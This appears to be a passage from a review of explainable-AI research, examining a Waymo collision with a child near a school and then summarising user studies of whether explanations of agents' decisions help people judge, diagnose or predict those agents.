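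Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It did not name the model it used, but the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, believes it was similar to NIEON. The Robot Report noted that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

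If the estimate is right, the faster reaction was a real benefit. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the difference in speed comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner.

But the estimate appears to give the human driver the same approach speed as the Waymo. Braking removes a fixed amount of speed *squared* over a given distance, so the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from

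√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The Waymo would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. A human driver who needed a full second to react could have stopped in time from about 14 mph, so a human driving at that speed might have done better than the Waymo did at its higher speed.

These calculations assume that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car. A car that had slowed earlier would have reached the queue later, and she might already have crossed. As at the blind crossing, the answer depends on whether slowing changes the timing of the encounter or only the distance the car needs to stop.

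The starting point of a comparison can determine its result. In Tempe, a comparison that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have made the collision look almost unavoidable for a human, since a driver with a one-second reaction time would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake. Starting a few seconds earlier makes it look easy to avoid. The woman in Tempe was in view for several seconds, but the girl in the other crash was hidden, and the setting was the only evidence of danger until she appeared.

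Koopman argues that this evidence was enough, because a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event during school drop-off and a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before seeing anyone. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might also have chosen another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, called on Waymo to release the video and show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

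Koopman's careful driver is also hypothetical, and he gives no measurements of how fast real drivers pass a queue outside a school. The Waymo was already 8 mph below the limit. Still, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 mph for 100 metres would have added less than two seconds. Even if a child stepped out in front of the car on only one such drive in 10,000, the total delay would be about five hours for each collision avoided.

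The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed.

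The human comparison leaves out the software's choice of speed. To explain that choice, investigators would need to know which speeds the software considered and what probability it assigned to someone stepping out from the queue. If it assigned almost no probability to a hidden child, its predictions were at fault. If it estimated the risk correctly and still chose 17 mph, investigators would need to examine the weight it gave to delay.

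## Whether the explanations help people

A correct explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Researchers can test this by giving people a task, explaining the agent to only some of them and comparing the results, but they seldom do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations had tested it on users.

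Existing studies suggest that an explanation helps people judge the case it explains, but there is much less evidence that it helps them judge later cases.

### Judging a trade-off

In 2020, Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations, which compare a robot's plan with alternatives, on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to treat them as their own priorities. They saw three plans for a robot delivering a package across a building and decided whether each was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities from the participant's.

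All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw an explanation that described one to three alternative routes and the gains and losses of each.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so people were not 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper puts it that way at one point. The published regression gives the probabilities. It starts from log-odds of 0.75, adds 1.34 for an explanation and subtracts 1.01 if the robot's priorities differ from the user's. With both, the log-odds are 1.08, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.08), or 75%. The table gives all four results for a typical participant and question:

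| Robot's priorities | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ from the user's | 44% | 75% |
| Match the user's | 68% | 89% |

An explanation made a right answer about 1.7 times as likely in the first row and 1.3 times as likely in the second. The first row matters more, because the main reason to check a robot's plan is to catch one with the wrong priorities. Without an explanation, people caught such plans less than half the time, and they were just as confident as when the priorities matched, at about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4.

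The delivery robot example shows why the explanations helped. Suppose a customer thinks a collision is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay. If the customer knows only that the robot will keep its speed, with a 2% risk of collision, they can't easily tell whether a better option exists. With an explanation, they also learn that slowing down would cut the risk to 0.5% and delay the delivery by four seconds. They can then work out that the lower risk is worth a delay of 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 seconds, more than the four it would take, and object to the robot's choice.

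The study doesn't establish that participants learned how the robot plans. The explanation supplied alternatives that the other group had to find on the map, so participants could succeed by arithmetic alone. They had also passed a test on applying price lists, and real users may not know their own priorities as exactly as a price list states them.

### Identifying an agent's priorities

In other studies, people had to work out an agent's priorities. For *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained driving agents with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping right, and Pacman agents that preferred different targets. The 127 participants for driving and 159 for Pacman decided which of two objectives each agent favoured, or whether it was indifferent.

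Participants who saw reward bars, a chart of the agent's component values, did significantly better in both games than those who saw only video clips. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities hard to tell apart. People with reward bars got 44% or 55% of the answers about it right, depending on how the researchers had chosen the situations, compared with 18% or 26% for people without them. Clips of critical states, chosen with HIGHLIGHTS, helped people more than ordinary clips did, but only in Pacman.

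*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined the bars with a video of what the agent could have done instead. The paper's program, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it continue for seven steps, and shows the result alongside what it actually did. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types in turn, each for a different agent.

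| What participants saw | Right answers, first study | Right answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

If participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the Pacman and driving studies, guessing would give the right answer about a third of the time. In that case, the videos or the bars alone were only modestly better than guessing, while the combination helped much more.

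The choice of situations mattered here too. When Amitai and colleagues tried states with large gaps between action values, the two videos were almost identical, because the agent undid the forced action straight away. They instead chose states by how much the final positions differed in value. Choosing states with a large gap in action values, the usual sign of a critical state, can therefore produce poor examples for an explanation.

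*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) reports the same advantage for reward bars combined with "contrastive highlights", in studies of 90 and 50 people. This is not an independent replication, because it has the same authors as the COViz studies and contrastive highlights work in the same way as COViz. The numbers of participants are also so similar that these may be the same experiments.

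The bars can also mislead people about what the agent will do, even if they help people identify the rewards that the designers set. The agents in these studies used HRA, which calculates each component value as if the agent will pursue that objective separately.

### Finding what went wrong

ACTER finds actions that would have avoided a failure. In 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether seeing these actions helps people diagnose other failures. Sixty participants studied ten simulated highway crashes with explanations. One group saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

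| | Saw the replacement action | Saw only where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, each group gave 270 answers, and these percentages differ by one answer in the first row and four in the second. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even if every answer were independent, the results would fit a true advantage of about 9 percentage points in finding the action or 5 in correcting it. The study also had no group without explanations, so both kinds may have helped equally, or neither may have helped.

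A newer study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), found a large benefit. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four still images from it. With each image, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. Participants then chose from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it.

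People with the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without them, and both groups took about the same time. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% of people with the pictures and 3% of those without them identified.

The pictures almost revealed the cause of the failure. If a stove appears in the generated picture but not in the real one, people can easily guess that the missing stove caused the failure. This helps explain that failure, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could diagnose the next one without a picture.

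Two small studies from 2026 looked at people debugging language-model agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger that shows each of an agent's steps alongside the changes it made to the code. Among twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, those with the debugger identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with ordinary logs in 2 of 12. In one case, the debugger made it easy to see that an edit a tool had reported as successful never reached the code.

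The paper calls the difference statistically significant for both bugs, but each result was 3 of 5 people against 1 of 6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. The groups' median scores on questions about what an agent had done during a run were almost equal, at 67% and 64%.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested reports that GPT-4 wrote from a coding agent's log. Each report included a diagram, a likely cause of the failure and a change that would have led to success. Ten developers identified the cause with 89% accuracy using the reports, 68% using an ordinary chatbot's explanations and 42% using the raw log. For ten people in non-technical jobs, the figures were 76%, 52% and 18%.

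This is weak evidence. Each person saw one failure in each format, and ten right-or-wrong answers can't average 89%, so Joshi must have given partial credit on a scale that the paper doesn't explain. The system also misclassified 6 of the 32 failures Joshi checked it on, so even a clear report on one of those six would describe the wrong problem.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

In a 2019 study, Anderson and colleagues asked 124 people without training in AI to predict an agent's decisions and describe how it made them. Each of four groups saw either reward bars, saliency maps, both, or neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's values. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. They described how the agent made its decisions at the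 end.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. But nobody's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and the value of the explanations varied from one decision to the next:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- At two, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing.
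- At three, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.

Too much information seems to have caused the last result. People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as picking the weakest enemy, while some of those with both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

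Contrastive explanations ought to be shorter than full ones because they give only the reasons for choosing one option over another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card contains six reasons. Explaining why it took its own card rather than a colleague's requires only two, that it had the card and that it preferred to use its own. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive explanations and reported more trust and understanding. However, explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and full explanations were sometimes worse than none.

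Röber and colleagues' own experiment used a program that estimates house prices, but it distinguishes between using an explanation and learning from it. Some of the 236 participants saw a single altered version of a house that would have changed the program's estimate, while others saw ranges of features that would have changed it. People who saw ranges judged the true price better than people without explanations while the estimate and the explanation were on the screen. The improvement with single examples was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between ranges and single examples, so the "superiority" of ranges that the paper reports is uncertain.

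Röber and colleagues then took the estimates and explanations away and asked participants to predict the program's estimates for other houses. No group did significantly better than the rest.

Explanations could easily give ranges for an agent's weights. "The robot slows down if a collision counts as anything from 267 to 2,000 seconds" contains more information than the lower figure alone, but it is still unclear whether people would make better use of it.

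### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that judging a trade-off is easier than diagnosing a chain of events. Sukkerd and colleagues showed participants the gains, the losses and the priorities. To correct one of ACTER's crashes, a person has to follow several vehicles through a series of moves, imagine a different action, and work out its consequences. Gajcin and Dusparic also suspect that the task was too complex for counterfactuals alone.

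This can't be the whole reason, because participants in the coffee study also had to give a diagnosis, and the explanations helped them a lot. They could see the explanation of the failure while they answered, and so could the people who judged trade-offs or identified priorities. Participants could not see the explanations while they answered in the ACTER study, while they predicted a decision in Anderson and colleagues' study, or while they predicted a price in Röber and colleagues' study. None of these three tests showed a clear gain.

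People seem to carry little over from one explained case to the next. The better descriptions in Anderson and colleagues' study are a partial exception, but a good general account of an agent may be too vague to predict a particular choice.

Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for why participants didn't do better. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that people who know reinforcement learning might do better, and nobody has shown otherwise for ACTER. But in Joshi's study, non-technical participants gained more than developers did, and the computer scientists who used AgentStepper's debugger understood the agent's run barely better than those who read logs.

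The more favourable studies apply to an accident investigator, who has the explanation of the crash at hand. A safety driver deciding whether to take over at the next junction has to generalize from past cases, and the evidence that explanations help with this is poor.

### Confidence and preference

In the ACTER study, people who saw the replacement actions reported significantly more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.034) but performed no better. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence and note that Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had found it with explanations of other AI decisions. This is a serious concern because an overconfident user may rely on an agent in the wrong situations. However, the evidence from this study is weak. It compared eight ratings, and none met the threshold of about p < 0.006 that a standard correction for that many comparisons would require.

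In the COViz studies, the combined explanation led to far more right answers, but people were no more confident in them. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combined explanation last, so choosing by these ratings would have meant rejecting the explanation that led to the most right answers in favor of the one that led to the fewest.

People's preferences don't always match the designers' criteria. Many methods look for the counterfactual closest to what happened. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases.

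### A checklist for judging an explanation

Ratings can't show whether an explanation is true or whether it taught anyone anything. Three tests can:

1. **Does making the named change reverse the decision?** If the explanation is that the delivery robot gave collisions too little weight, raise the weight above 267 seconds and run the robot again. It should slow down. Plausible explanations often fail such tests, as Shen and colleagues found with the steps that language-model judges blamed for failed runs. A claim that slowing would have spared the pedestrian needs a separate rerun, with chance held fixed.
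2. **Does an unrelated change leave the decision alone?** Raising the weight on tyre wear by a third should not make the robot slow down at the crossing. If it does, the decision was probably close to a tie, and many other changes would have "explained" it equally well. Try several unrelated changes of similar size, and repeat each one if the agent acts partly at random.
3. **Can a reader predict the next case?** Take away the explanation and describe two new crossings where slowing costs two seconds. At the first it cuts the chance of a collision by 1.5 percentage points, and at the second by 0.5. The switching weights are about 133 and 400 seconds. With its weight of 200, the robot will slow at the first crossing and keep its speed at the second. A reader who has learned only that "the robot puts speed before safety" will get the first one wrong.

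The third test needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and a mixture of cases so that people can't succeed by always giving the same answer. It also needs about 390 independent answers per group to reliably detect an improvement from 42% to 52%, which is more than the ACTER study had.

It also helps to ask people how confident they are and to score their answers as Sukkerd and colleagues did, from +4 for a right answer given with complete confidence to −4 for an equally confident wrong one. When the robot's priorities differed from the user's, their regression estimated an average score of about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.
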